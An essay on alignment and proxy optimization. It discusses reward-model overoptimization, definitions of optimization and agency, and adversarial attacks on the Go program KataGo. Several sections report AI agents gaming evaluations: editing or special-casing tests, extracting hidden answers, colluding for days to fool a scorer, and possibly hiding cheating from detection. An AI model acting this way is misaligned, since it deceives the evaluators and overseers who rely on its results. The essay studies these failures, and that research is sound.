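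The critic in the discussion also gave an example of reaching an edge case without self-deception. A woman who wants to save lives might decide that people uploaded into a pleasant computer simulation would still be alive, and so help freeze people's heads for later uploading. Judged by what evolution selected for, this is a bizarre loophole, since uploaded people have no genes. But she is applying her idea of a life to a new case, not looking for a loophole, and anyone who agrees that uploaded people are alive won't consider it a mistake.

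### The most face-like face

If capable agents will meet strange cases anyway, it matters how badly their learned concepts fail there. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile because leaving out a single component can ruin the result. For example, an AI system that understood everything about a good life except boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a face, yet systems that learn from photographs don't leave out the nose. She showed eight computer-generated faces, not cherry-picked, and said that hardly any she had seen were obviously misshapen, although one was made of neon green goo. She thinks that someone who leaves boredom out when writing down human values from memory is making the same kind of mistake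 as a child who leaves out the nose when drawing a face from memory.

Grace also argues that an AI system's values don't have to match anyone's exactly. People differ from one another, and one person could reach different values depending on how her reflection went. If all of these are acceptable, there is a region of acceptable values, and the question is whether training lands inside it. She expects more data to bring the system's values closer to that region, unless training produces a system that only pretends to have the intended values.

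Nate Soares, then at MIRI, replied that he would be impressed when the *most* face-like image a system could produce still looked human. This started an argument about what "most face-like" means. The faces came from a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real photographs. One reader pointed out that if you set all the generator's random inputs to zero, their most probable value, you get a normal face. Others took Soares to mean the image that the discriminator would score highest. They expected that image to be horrifying, though one admitted he hadn't tried it.

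The two readings correspond to two ways of using what a system has learned. Someone who asks a generator for a face will rarely get green goo, but someone who searches for the image with the highest score may get it every time. Grace's faces are good evidence that machines can learn complicated concepts well enough to imitate examples, but they don't show that a learned score stays reliable when someone searches for whatever scores highest. One reader drew the same contrast for essays, saying that someone who wants a really good essay doesn't want a typical one, and that a system that produces only typical essays won't improve on the people it learned from.

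Turner answered Soares with the same point he makes about planning. He isn't looking for the relationship that would most strongly activate his concept of a great relationship, and he doesn't expect an AI system to choose its plans that way either. So the argument about faces, like the one about Liemonds, depends on how the system makes choices.

More data may also help less with values than Grace hopes. People are excellent judges of faces, but they can be wrong about whether a plan is good, and a system that learns from their labels will copy their mistakes.

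### Would people be disasters for one another?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined the argument that extreme optimization of a slightly wrong goal must end badly. Let U be true utility and V a slightly wrong version of it. Among ordinary options, the two go together. An extreme search looks through a far larger space of options, where they may have nothing to do with each other. In that case, learning that an option has the highest possible V tells you nothing about its U:

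E[U | V is at its maximum] = E[U]

The expected result is then as good as a random arrangement of matter, which most people would consider worthless.

Carlsmith says this argument doesn't prove that the goal has to be exactly right, because it doesn't show when and why the connection between U and V breaks down. In the theorems of Kwa and colleagues, for example, the harm depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

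He also points out that the argument, as stated, applies to people. Suppose two utilitarians have slightly different ideas of the best kind of pleasure. If every small difference is fatal under extreme optimization, each should expect a future run by the other to be about as worthless as one full of paperclips. A person should even worry about what she would do with such power after reading a book that slightly changed her values. Anyone who finds this absurd has to weaken the argument or add a further claim, such as that people's values would converge if they thought for long enough. If people's differences turn out to be harmless, that may help us identify which differences would be harmless in an AI system.

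But small errors in a definition aren't obviously harmless. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, but after that one train goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Moral systems likewise agree that stealing from the poor is wrong but disagree in extreme cases. Carlsmith thinks many people would produce far better outcomes than a paperclip maximizer, so he is suspicious of requiring exact agreement. His comparison shows that the step from "slightly wrong" to "worthless" needs more support than it usually gets, but it doesn't show that small errors are safe.

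### How far to follow a speculative danger

In the game Builder/Breaker, one player proposes methods and the other describes ways they could fail. Turner complains that researchers start to treat each speculative danger as if it were certain. They end up exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space", and he gives the hope for worst-case robustness as an example. Suppose a simple method has a 10 percent chance of failing because of some imagined danger. Replacing it with a complicated method that avoids the danger, but has a 50 percent chance of failing for ordinary reasons, makes things worse.

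Demski answered that the rules don't require this, since they let the builder dismiss improbable dangers and return later to a method that looked unpromising. People who treat every counterexample as decisive may be playing badly. Turner largely accepted this and said he had been criticizing the game as he remembered people playing it.

They still disagreed about evidence. Turner thought that experiments could settle much of what the players argue about, so researchers shouldn't give up on a method while their uncertainty is large and easy to reduce. Demski was happy to let the builder run an experiment as a move in the game, but he doubted that experiments on today's systems reveal much about far more capable ones. He compared relying on them to judging the land beyond the next hill from this side. Since humanity may get only one chance with such systems, he wanted very rigorous arguments.

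Demski and Turner disagreed about what training selects for. Demski suggested that a large enough network may contain, even before training, one part that would do what its designers want and another that models the training process and aims for a good score. If both do well in training, something other than the score has to favor the first. Turner expected the network to learn simple features first, such as detectors for edges in images, which would then shape what it learned later. He also objected that Demski's argument would count against any way of scoring a network, even a perfect one. Demski said he would consider this danger basically solved if someone showed that a preference for simplicity filters out the second kind of part, but that nobody had.

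### Before the agent cares, and after

Turner's position is a good answer to pressure from a system's own planning where the system can recognize the error. It doesn't address pressure from training, because it assumes an agent that already cares about roughly the right thing, and training has to produce that agent first. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) rates popular alignment methods by how able and how motivated the main system would be to exploit a helper system that people use to align it. By these subjective ratings, every method carries some risk of this and many carry a high risk. A reward model is one such helper, and training can exploit its errors even if the system being trained has no interest in the reward model's score.

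The two participants who argued about Liemonds also disagreed about whether training would remove a habit of exploiting errors. In the critic's example, the agent finds a new error in its value network every 100 training steps, and people need about 50 steps to correct it. Until they do, training rewards the agent's habit of trying odd plans. The correction fixes the value network but doesn't punish the habit, which remains when the next error appears. The defender thought the habit would fade anyway, because training rewards the habits that lead to real diamonds much more steadily. Both accounts are plausible, and neither participant offered an experiment.

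Outsiders can still fool a system even if its training goes well. The defender admitted that he might accept a fake diamond if a jewelry store that seemed reputable told him it was real. An agent that knows this about itself can avoid dubious sellers, but not one it has no reason to doubt. FAR AI is less worried about this than about weak helpers, since an aligned system that outsiders can fool isn't necessarily dangerous. The danger depends on what they can get it to do. An assistant that buys a fake diamond costs its owner some money, but a system that controls a building full of machinery might open the door to a thief who has convinced it that he is the owner.

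## Whether current AI systems find the flaws in their measures

The two people who argued about Liemonds had no experiment showing whether training removes a habit of exploiting errors. There is much more evidence on the related question of whether AI systems exploit flaws in the measures people apply to them, such as reward models and software tests.

### The best of 60,000 answers

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how a language model's answers get worse as it optimizes harder for its reward, the kind of decline that Kwa and colleagues later tried to explain. This takes many judgments of answers, and human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had this "gold" model pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and used most of its choices to train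 smaller reward models, the proxies. They then optimized a language model's answers for a proxy's score and checked how the gold model scored those answers.

They optimized in two ways, by keeping the answer with the highest proxy score out of n and by reinforcement learning. Both times, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gold score R closely followed these formulas:

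Best of n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The number α reflects how quickly optimization raises the gold score at first, and β reflects how strongly it lowers the score later. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, keeping the best of six answers gives a gold score of about 0.74, and keeping the best of 147 gives 1. Keeping the best of 22,000 gives 0.75, hardly better than the best of six. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

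Gold scores were higher when the proxies were larger or trained on more comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. But a larger language model didn't exploit the proxy more. When Gao and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. So greater ability doesn't always lead to more exploitation, though these models were only writing answers, not planning how to raise a score.

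The gold score would not have fallen if the proxies' errors had been well-behaved random noise, unrelated to quality. The proxies must have had some other kind of error, which fits Kwa and colleagues' suspicion that errors depend on quality. The gold model was itself a reward model, so a bad answer that both it and the proxy scored too highly would have counted as good.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in *direct alignment algorithms*, which train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods well too. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the shape. Correcting for the known tendency to reward long answers didn't stop the decline and may have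 made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of the amount of preference data.

These results help the case for limiting optimization, because a moderate amount improved the answers and the peak in quality was predictable. In this setting, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early. But reinforcement learning moved the language model much further from its original behavior than best-of-n selection did for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method may be wrong for the other. Gao and colleagues could find the peak only because they had a gold score to check against, while a developer with only the proxy score would see it rise the whole time.

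### Tests that no honest program can pass

Unlike Gao and colleagues' language models, which could not inspect the reward model, a coding agent can often read the tests used to grade its work. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often such agents exploit the tests. They changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the instructions, and told the agents to follow the instructions if the two conflicted. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while one test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. A correct program fails such a test, so an agent whose program passes must have cheated.

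The tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of repairs to be made in real software with many files. In the "one-off" version of each task, one test accepted only a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, two tests required different answers to the same question. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues discarded any changed task if the original, correct repair could still pass its tests.

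OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote programs that handled the tested number as a special case, returned an object that counts as equal to anything, or tracked how often a test had called them and changed their answer accordingly. Writing such programs doesn't break the ban on editing tests, much as the agent in the cauldron story stayed within its 50-kilogram limit by building other agents.

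The same experiments also provide the best evidence that how often models cheat depends on their instructions and on the options they are given. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with a loosely worded prompt and 1 percent of the time with one that told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from over 85 percent to 33 percent. The wording mattered less on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 cheated on 66 percent of the conflicting tasks with a looser prompt and 54 percent with a strict one. But when Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. This option reduced cheating much less for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

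An agent that cared only about passing the tests would have no reason to flag a problem, so the drop gives some support to people like Turner, who doubt that a system must look for whatever scores highest. Much of the cheating may happen because the agent has no good way to report a problem and guesses that its user wants the tests to pass. This explanation is weaker for the 54 percent, since the strict prompt had already told the agent to stop.

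Zhong and colleagues also tried hiding the tests, which brought successful cheating close to zero but made the agents worse at the original, possible tasks. Like a quantilizer, hiding the tests gives up some performance to reduce exploitation of the measure. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on the original tasks and prevented test editing, but not the other ways of cheating.

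More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. All these models date from 2025. Every task was impossible to pass honestly, so the rates don't show how often a model cheats when an honest solution is available.

### Eleven hours or 270

Ordinary tasks don't have such a clear definition of cheating. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, needs a definition of success to calculate a model's *time horizon*. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

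When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts as cheating any behavior that improves the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task disallows. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depends on what METR does with such attempts:

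| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The way cheating is counted changes the result. Suppose a model tries a 20-hour task ten times, solves it honestly four times, cheats four times and fails twice. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 67 percent if the cheating attempts are left out, and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon would be below 20 hours at the first rate and above 20 hours at the other two.

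Counting cheats as failures shows how often the model did what METR asked, but underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model the same credit for finding the answer key as for doing the work. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

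METR was only measuring, like the farmer who counts red tomatoes. Unlike the tomatoes, though, GPT-5.6 Sol reacted to the measurement and found ways to pass METR's tasks without doing them. A measurement can therefore have the same problems as selection, even if nobody rewards the result, when the system being measured already selects actions that pass tests. So a definition that rarely fails may be unsafe even for measuring.

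Cheating can be hard to define even for researchers who set out to study it. In the board-game tasks of *CheatBench* (2026), a collection of tests for cheating, an agent has to win a chess or Go game from a favorable position. The tasks are meant to measure how well the agent plays, but the instructions don't explicitly forbid using a chess or Go program. Whether an agent that uses one has cheated depends on how much it should have inferred from the purpose of the task.

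METR was somewhat reassured because GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI noticed and reported it. If a later model showed much less misbehavior, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A developer who rejects every model with a high rate of detected cheating may end up with one that hides its cheating.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026) reports that the agents soon found a general way to cheat on the evaluation, then worked together for days to get its scorer to accept their cheats. Greenblatt and two other investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI to prepare the report.

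These agents spent days trying to fool the measure itself, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that capable agents will only occasionally stumble on a measure's flaws. Turner could reply that they were like the child who wants good evaluations from his mother, and that he never claimed such a child was safe. That would be consistent, but he would still have to explain how developers can reliably train agents that are like the other child. However, the investigation was short, and the agents' motives are harder to establish than their actions.

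### Broken without anyone trying

Measures also fail when nothing is searching for their flaws. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of these tasks were broken. It withdrew OpenAI's recommendation to use SWE-bench Pro in place of an older benchmark that had similar problems.

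An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed them, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 broken, or 27.4 percent of all the tasks. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so more may be broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, found that between 15 and 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable, which is a narrower category than broken.

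The tests in such a benchmark define what counts as solving a task. Some are so strict that they reject good solutions for not using a particular name that the instructions never mention. Others check so little that an incomplete repair passes. The engineers found tests that check too little in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and the agents found them in 4.1 percent. Both kinds of flaw are unintentional, since the tests came from real software projects, where programmers wrote them to check one particular change after discussing it with colleagues.

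This definition has an error rate near 30 percent, so nobody can defend it by saying its failures are rare. The errors are still correctable because the broken tasks stay the same while people look for them. OpenAI could remove the 249 tasks and recalculate every score.

Some models had also exploited the benchmark. A model that passes 80.3 percent of the 731 tasks passes 587. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of those it passed were broken. Weak tests may explain some of these passes, but a model could also pass an unfair test by finding out what the original programmers had written. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

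According to a software vendor's blog (Hyrax, 2026), researchers at Cursor, which makes a programming tool, estimated that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the fix in 63 percent of the tasks it passed. When they closed off the change histories and restricted internet access, its score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent.

Those two results conflict less than they seem to, because an agent that exploits a flaw doesn't necessarily need it. The model had looked up fixes for about 55 percent of all tasks, but its score fell by only about 14 percentage points when it no longer could. If its results on the other tasks stayed the same, it could solve roughly three quarters of the tasks it had looked up without that help. If the same is true of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's usual method may underestimate what that model can do, but no one has published a comparable test.

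### Losing to a bad player

The clearest example of a system that performs very well on average but has rare failures that can be found comes from Go. Players take turns placing stones on a board, and they capture a group of their opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and programmers measure the amount of search in *visits*. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

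Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's neural network to predict replies. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers blocked this method with a rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained the attacker again.

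The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring, apparently because KataGo fails to detect that the ring is in danger. It won over 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings and 72 percent when KataGo used 10 million visits per move. Training it took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. Human experts have learned to use the same trick without a computer's help.

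KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a network released in May 2023 after several months of this practice beat the original attacker in 94.1 percent of games, even without search. But it was still vulnerable to attackers trained against it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks and two further defenses. One was to alternate between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other was to replace KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design. These are the win rates of attackers trained against each version, including a figure from *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's account of the same research:

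| Version of the program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, practice with rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more practice | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, more practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table used a version of the ring. Defending against any one attack was fairly easy, and after each round the defended program usually won more than 95 percent of its games against the attacker it had just trained on. But an attacker using a slightly different ring, with other stones inside it, could beat it again. People find the variations about equally easy to deal with, because they understand what a ring is and can tell when it is in danger. KataGo seems to have learned to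 handle particular rings without learning the general idea. This is strong evidence for Wentworth's view that adding counterexamples one by one is no substitute for getting the concept right.

The defenses did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker with less than 5 percent of the defended program's computing power. It won 81 percent of games when the program used 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. Someone who expects only attackers with little computing power might be satisfied with this. Tseng and colleagues also think that training against a large enough collection of attacks could eventually protect a program completely, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defense.

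An agent's strength against ordinary opponents gives little warning of such a weakness. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that card-game agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points against an opponent trained to exploit them. The experiment used only one training run for each agent, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a three-game match against KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Before the match, he said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). In the deciding game, he played calmly for territory and avoided fights, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Shin therefore needed a handicap to beat KataGo by playing well, even though programs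 that lose to amateurs had beaten earlier versions without one.

KataGo did not itself search for rings, which fits the view that a system's flaws matter most when something is searching for them. A student who uses KataGo to review her own games can ignore the problem, but someone who enters it in an online tournament for money can't, because the attack is public and any opponent can learn it.

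## Testing definitions of optimization and agency

People who apply an imperfect measure to an AI system want to know whether the system searches for anything. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan worries that programmers could create an optimizer without noticing. A neural network trained to control a machine might learn to choose its actions by searching for whatever scores best on its own standard. If that standard has matched the programmers' reward so far, nothing looks wrong until the two favor different actions.

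Filan would like a definition of optimization that people can check by examining a program before running it, because one purpose of such a definition is to avoid running dangerous optimizers. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had found such a definition.

### A bottle cap and a liver

A natural first attempt is that a system optimizes for a goal to the extent that the goal does better than it would if the system didn't exist or did something random. Without its cap, a bottle of water would sooner or later spill or evaporate. So the cap counts as optimizing for water in the bottle, although it is only a rigid object. The person who designed it did the optimizing. (Filan gives Abram Demski credit for this example.)

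One reply is that "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of the cap than "an optimizer", and that only things without such a simple description should count as optimizers. Filan is uneasy about this, since a clumsy optimizer might also be easy to describe from its code. The reply also doesn't work for his second example, his own liver, because it is complicated. He couldn't earn any money without his liver, and given how the rest of his body works, hardly anything it could do would leave him richer, but it isn't optimizing his bank balance.

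A reader suggested that both objects at least come from optimizers (engineers and evolution), and that the definition might really be about things "downstream" of an optimizer. Filan answered that the earth's crust would then be downstream of something that optimizes for the number of Holiday Inns.

The cap and the liver are false positives. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, also by Filan, shows that the same definition has false negatives. It uses a method from moral philosophy, where Frankfurt cases are stories about people who seem responsible for what they did even though they couldn't have done otherwise. In a similar case for optimization, a chess program beats a beginner while an equally strong program is ready to take over if the first one fails. Removing the first program wouldn't change the result, so by the definition the first program wasn't optimizing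 for a win.

Another reader imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with mechanical arms, which no human could get off the bottle. An ordinary cap comes off when somebody twists it. Perhaps the range of obstacles something can overcome is what makes it an optimizer.

### Four definitions

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, called the basin of attraction. The system must keep this tendency when something disturbs it along the way.

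His first example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting an estimate x to make (x² − 2)² smaller. If someone overwrites the estimate with 1.3 while the program is running, it still ends at about 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. (Flint writes that any starting number will do, but with his code a negative guess can end at −1.414, and a guess of 100 produces larger and larger numbers that never settle.)

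Flint's definition applies to a whole system and doesn't require saying which part does the optimizing. A man who works to get rich forms an optimizing system together with his liver and the economy around him. Flint thinks asking whether the liver is the optimizer is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies or similar things for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. This definition depends on a system's internal workings, so of two programs that always behave the same way, one may be an optimizer and the other not. They call a network produced by training a mesa-optimizer if it is an optimizer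 in this sense.

For Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They illustrate this with a mouse that stands between two squares. The cheese is in the right square 90 percent of the time and in the left square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75 percent of the time and slips the other way otherwise. If it sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

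0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped the other way 75 percent of the time, setting off to the left would give it the 70 percent chance. The mouse is an agent because it would switch to the left if it learned of this change.

The formal version separates each variable from its mechanism, meaning the rule for how the variable depends on its causes. A variable D is a decision that serves a goal U if D's mechanism responds to changes in U's mechanism, and two further conditions hold:

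1. The response continues when U no longer affects anything else.
2. The response stops when D no longer affects anything.

The first condition shows that U matters for its own sake. The mouse values the cheese in this way, but not its own position on the floor. The second condition shows that D changes because of its effects.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a yes or no. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they treat a system as having a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps to predict its behavior. For each level of success at the goal, they construct the most random policy that achieves it. They then take whichever of these policies, m, best predicts the real system, and compare its predictions with random guessing:

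MEG = E[Σ (ln m(D) − ln(1/k))]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The sum is over the system's decisions, k is the number of options in each decision, and m(D) is the probability that m assigns to the option the system chose. E is the average over the situations the system encounters.

In their example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best model also predicts "toward the cheese" with a probability of 80 percent, so:

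MEG = 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because failing that consistently is not accidental either.

### Five cases

An asterisk marks a verdict that seems to follow from the definition but doesn't appear in the work that proposes it.

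| Case | Flint | Hubinger and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No* | Zero or the maximum, depending on the model* |
| Ball rolling into a valley | Yes, weakly | No* | No, if the test is careful* | The maximum* |
| Thermostat | Yes, together with the heater and room* | No* | Not alone, but yes with its designers | The maximum* |
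| Chess program with tree search | Yes, against weaker players* | Yes | Only if it can learn of the change* | High* |
| Network that acts by many heuristics | Depends on what it controls* | No | Usually not alone, but yes with its training | High if its behavior fits a goal* |

A bottle cap doesn't count as optimizing under Flint's definition, because water already in the bottle stays there. The target set is no smaller than the basin of attraction, and a drop that gets out doesn't return. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock isn't an agent by their definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

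The cap's MEG score depends on how someone models it. If staying in place is its only option, the score is 0, because there is nothing to predict. If the model gives it two options, holding and leaking, the score is 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse's, because the goal of keeping water in the bottle perfectly predicts that the cap always holds. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends heavily on the choice of variables. They recommend reading the score as how much evidence those variables provide about a system's goal-directedness, and one choice between two options can't provide much.

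An extreme choice of variables makes everything look goal-directed, because any system that behaves predictably is perfectly directed toward doing exactly what it does. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which behaves ideally for the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

### The ball, the thermostat and the chess program

The ball meets Flint's definition because it still reaches the bottom if someone pushes it partway back up the slope. He calls this a weak degree of optimization, since a small fence would stop the ball but not a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom. *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring optimization" and notes that most attempts at a definition include them. MEG can't distinguish the ball from the mouse at all. The ball always rolls toward the bottom, whichever side it starts on, so the goal of reaching the bottom predicts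 every move.

Kenton's test can tell a rolling ball from an agent that wants to be low, but only if the experimenter chooses the change carefully. If she tilts the ground so that the low point is on the other side, the ball rolls the other way, as if it had adapted its policy to stay low. If she instead leaves the slope alone and installs a lift that carries anything at the bottom back up the hill, the ball still rolls down to the lift, while an agent that wanted to be low and knew about the lift would stop short of it. Kenton and colleagues say their procedure can produce false positives unless some strong assumptions hold, including that only decisions respond to changes in this way.

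A thermostat compares the temperature with a set point and switches a heater on or off. It contains something like a goal but doesn't search through options, so it doesn't meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent, because if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold and make the room colder. They do count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

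Hubinger and colleagues' standard example of an optimizer is a chess program with tree search. Flint's definition counts the program as an optimizer only if its opponent is weak enough. When it plays a beginner, the game tends toward a win for the program from a wide range of positions, even if somebody removes one of its pawns. The game has no such tendency when the same program plays a much stronger opponent.

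MEG also depends on how hard the goal is. A program that chooses among 30 legal moves at each of 40 turns can score at most 40 ln 30, or about 136, and it reaches that maximum only if every turn has a single best move. Against a beginner, many moves lead to a win, so winning is weaker evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues found this effect in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 18.9 when it was four squares long.

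### Heuristics that do the work of search

The most important disagreement in the table is about the network of heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues exclude it because it doesn't search, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

In one of their own examples, an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. Later it enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects, and it heads for the red objects. The agent might be searching for routes to red things, but it might also have learned a large set of rules for turning toward red at each kind of corner. An agent that follows such rules isn't an optimizer by their definition, but it makes the same mistake. The search-based agent would probably cope better with unfamiliar corners, and might therefore be more dangerous, but an auditor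 who looked only for search would approve the rule-based agent.

A program can even find the best option without rules of thumb or search. One reader of Flint's essay gave the example of minimizing a function by calculus. To make (x − 3)² as small as possible, a program can set the derivative, 2(x − 3), to zero and solve to get x = 3. It gets the same result as an optimizer without comparing candidates, which Hubinger and colleagues require, or moving gradually toward the answer in the way Flint describes.

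Whether Flint's definition applies depends on what the network does, not how it works inside. A network that only labels faces in photographs isn't part of an optimizing system. If a similar network steers a robot that keeps returning to its target after people push it away, the robot and its surroundings form an optimizing system.

Kenton and colleagues say that a network usually isn't an agent after training, because it no longer adapts when its actions have different effects. This is less clear for current language models, which can react to new information without retraining. The coding agents in *ImpossibleBench*, for example, cheated much less often when they could flag a task for a person. Like the mouse on the ice, they changed their behavior when their options changed. Someone who tests only whether a model's weights adapt would miss this.

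### Which mistake is worse?

An auditor wastes time if a list of suspected optimizers includes a bottle cap, but will miss a dangerous system that the list leaves out. Suppose a thorough investigation costs $10,000 and reliably prevents the harm, while releasing a dangerous system costs $100 million. Investigating a system is then worthwhile if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the auditor should accept that nearly every investigation will turn out to have been unnecessary.

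But too many false positives can cause false negatives. Suppose the auditor has time for 50 investigations a year, and her definition flags 5,000 systems, of which one is dangerous. If she can't tell which are more urgent and picks at random, she has a 1 percent chance of investigating the dangerous one. A definition that included every thermostat would be useless to her for the same reason, even though it would catch every optimizer.

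When people use a definition to think, a false positive can lead them to group together things that need different responses. A reviewer of Flint's essay objected that his definition would put pandemics and runaway global warming in the same category as AI risk, since bacteria spread and warming can feed on itself. The reviewer wanted to reserve "agent" for systems that also learn, and so can reach their goals in many worlds without knowing beforehand which one they are in.

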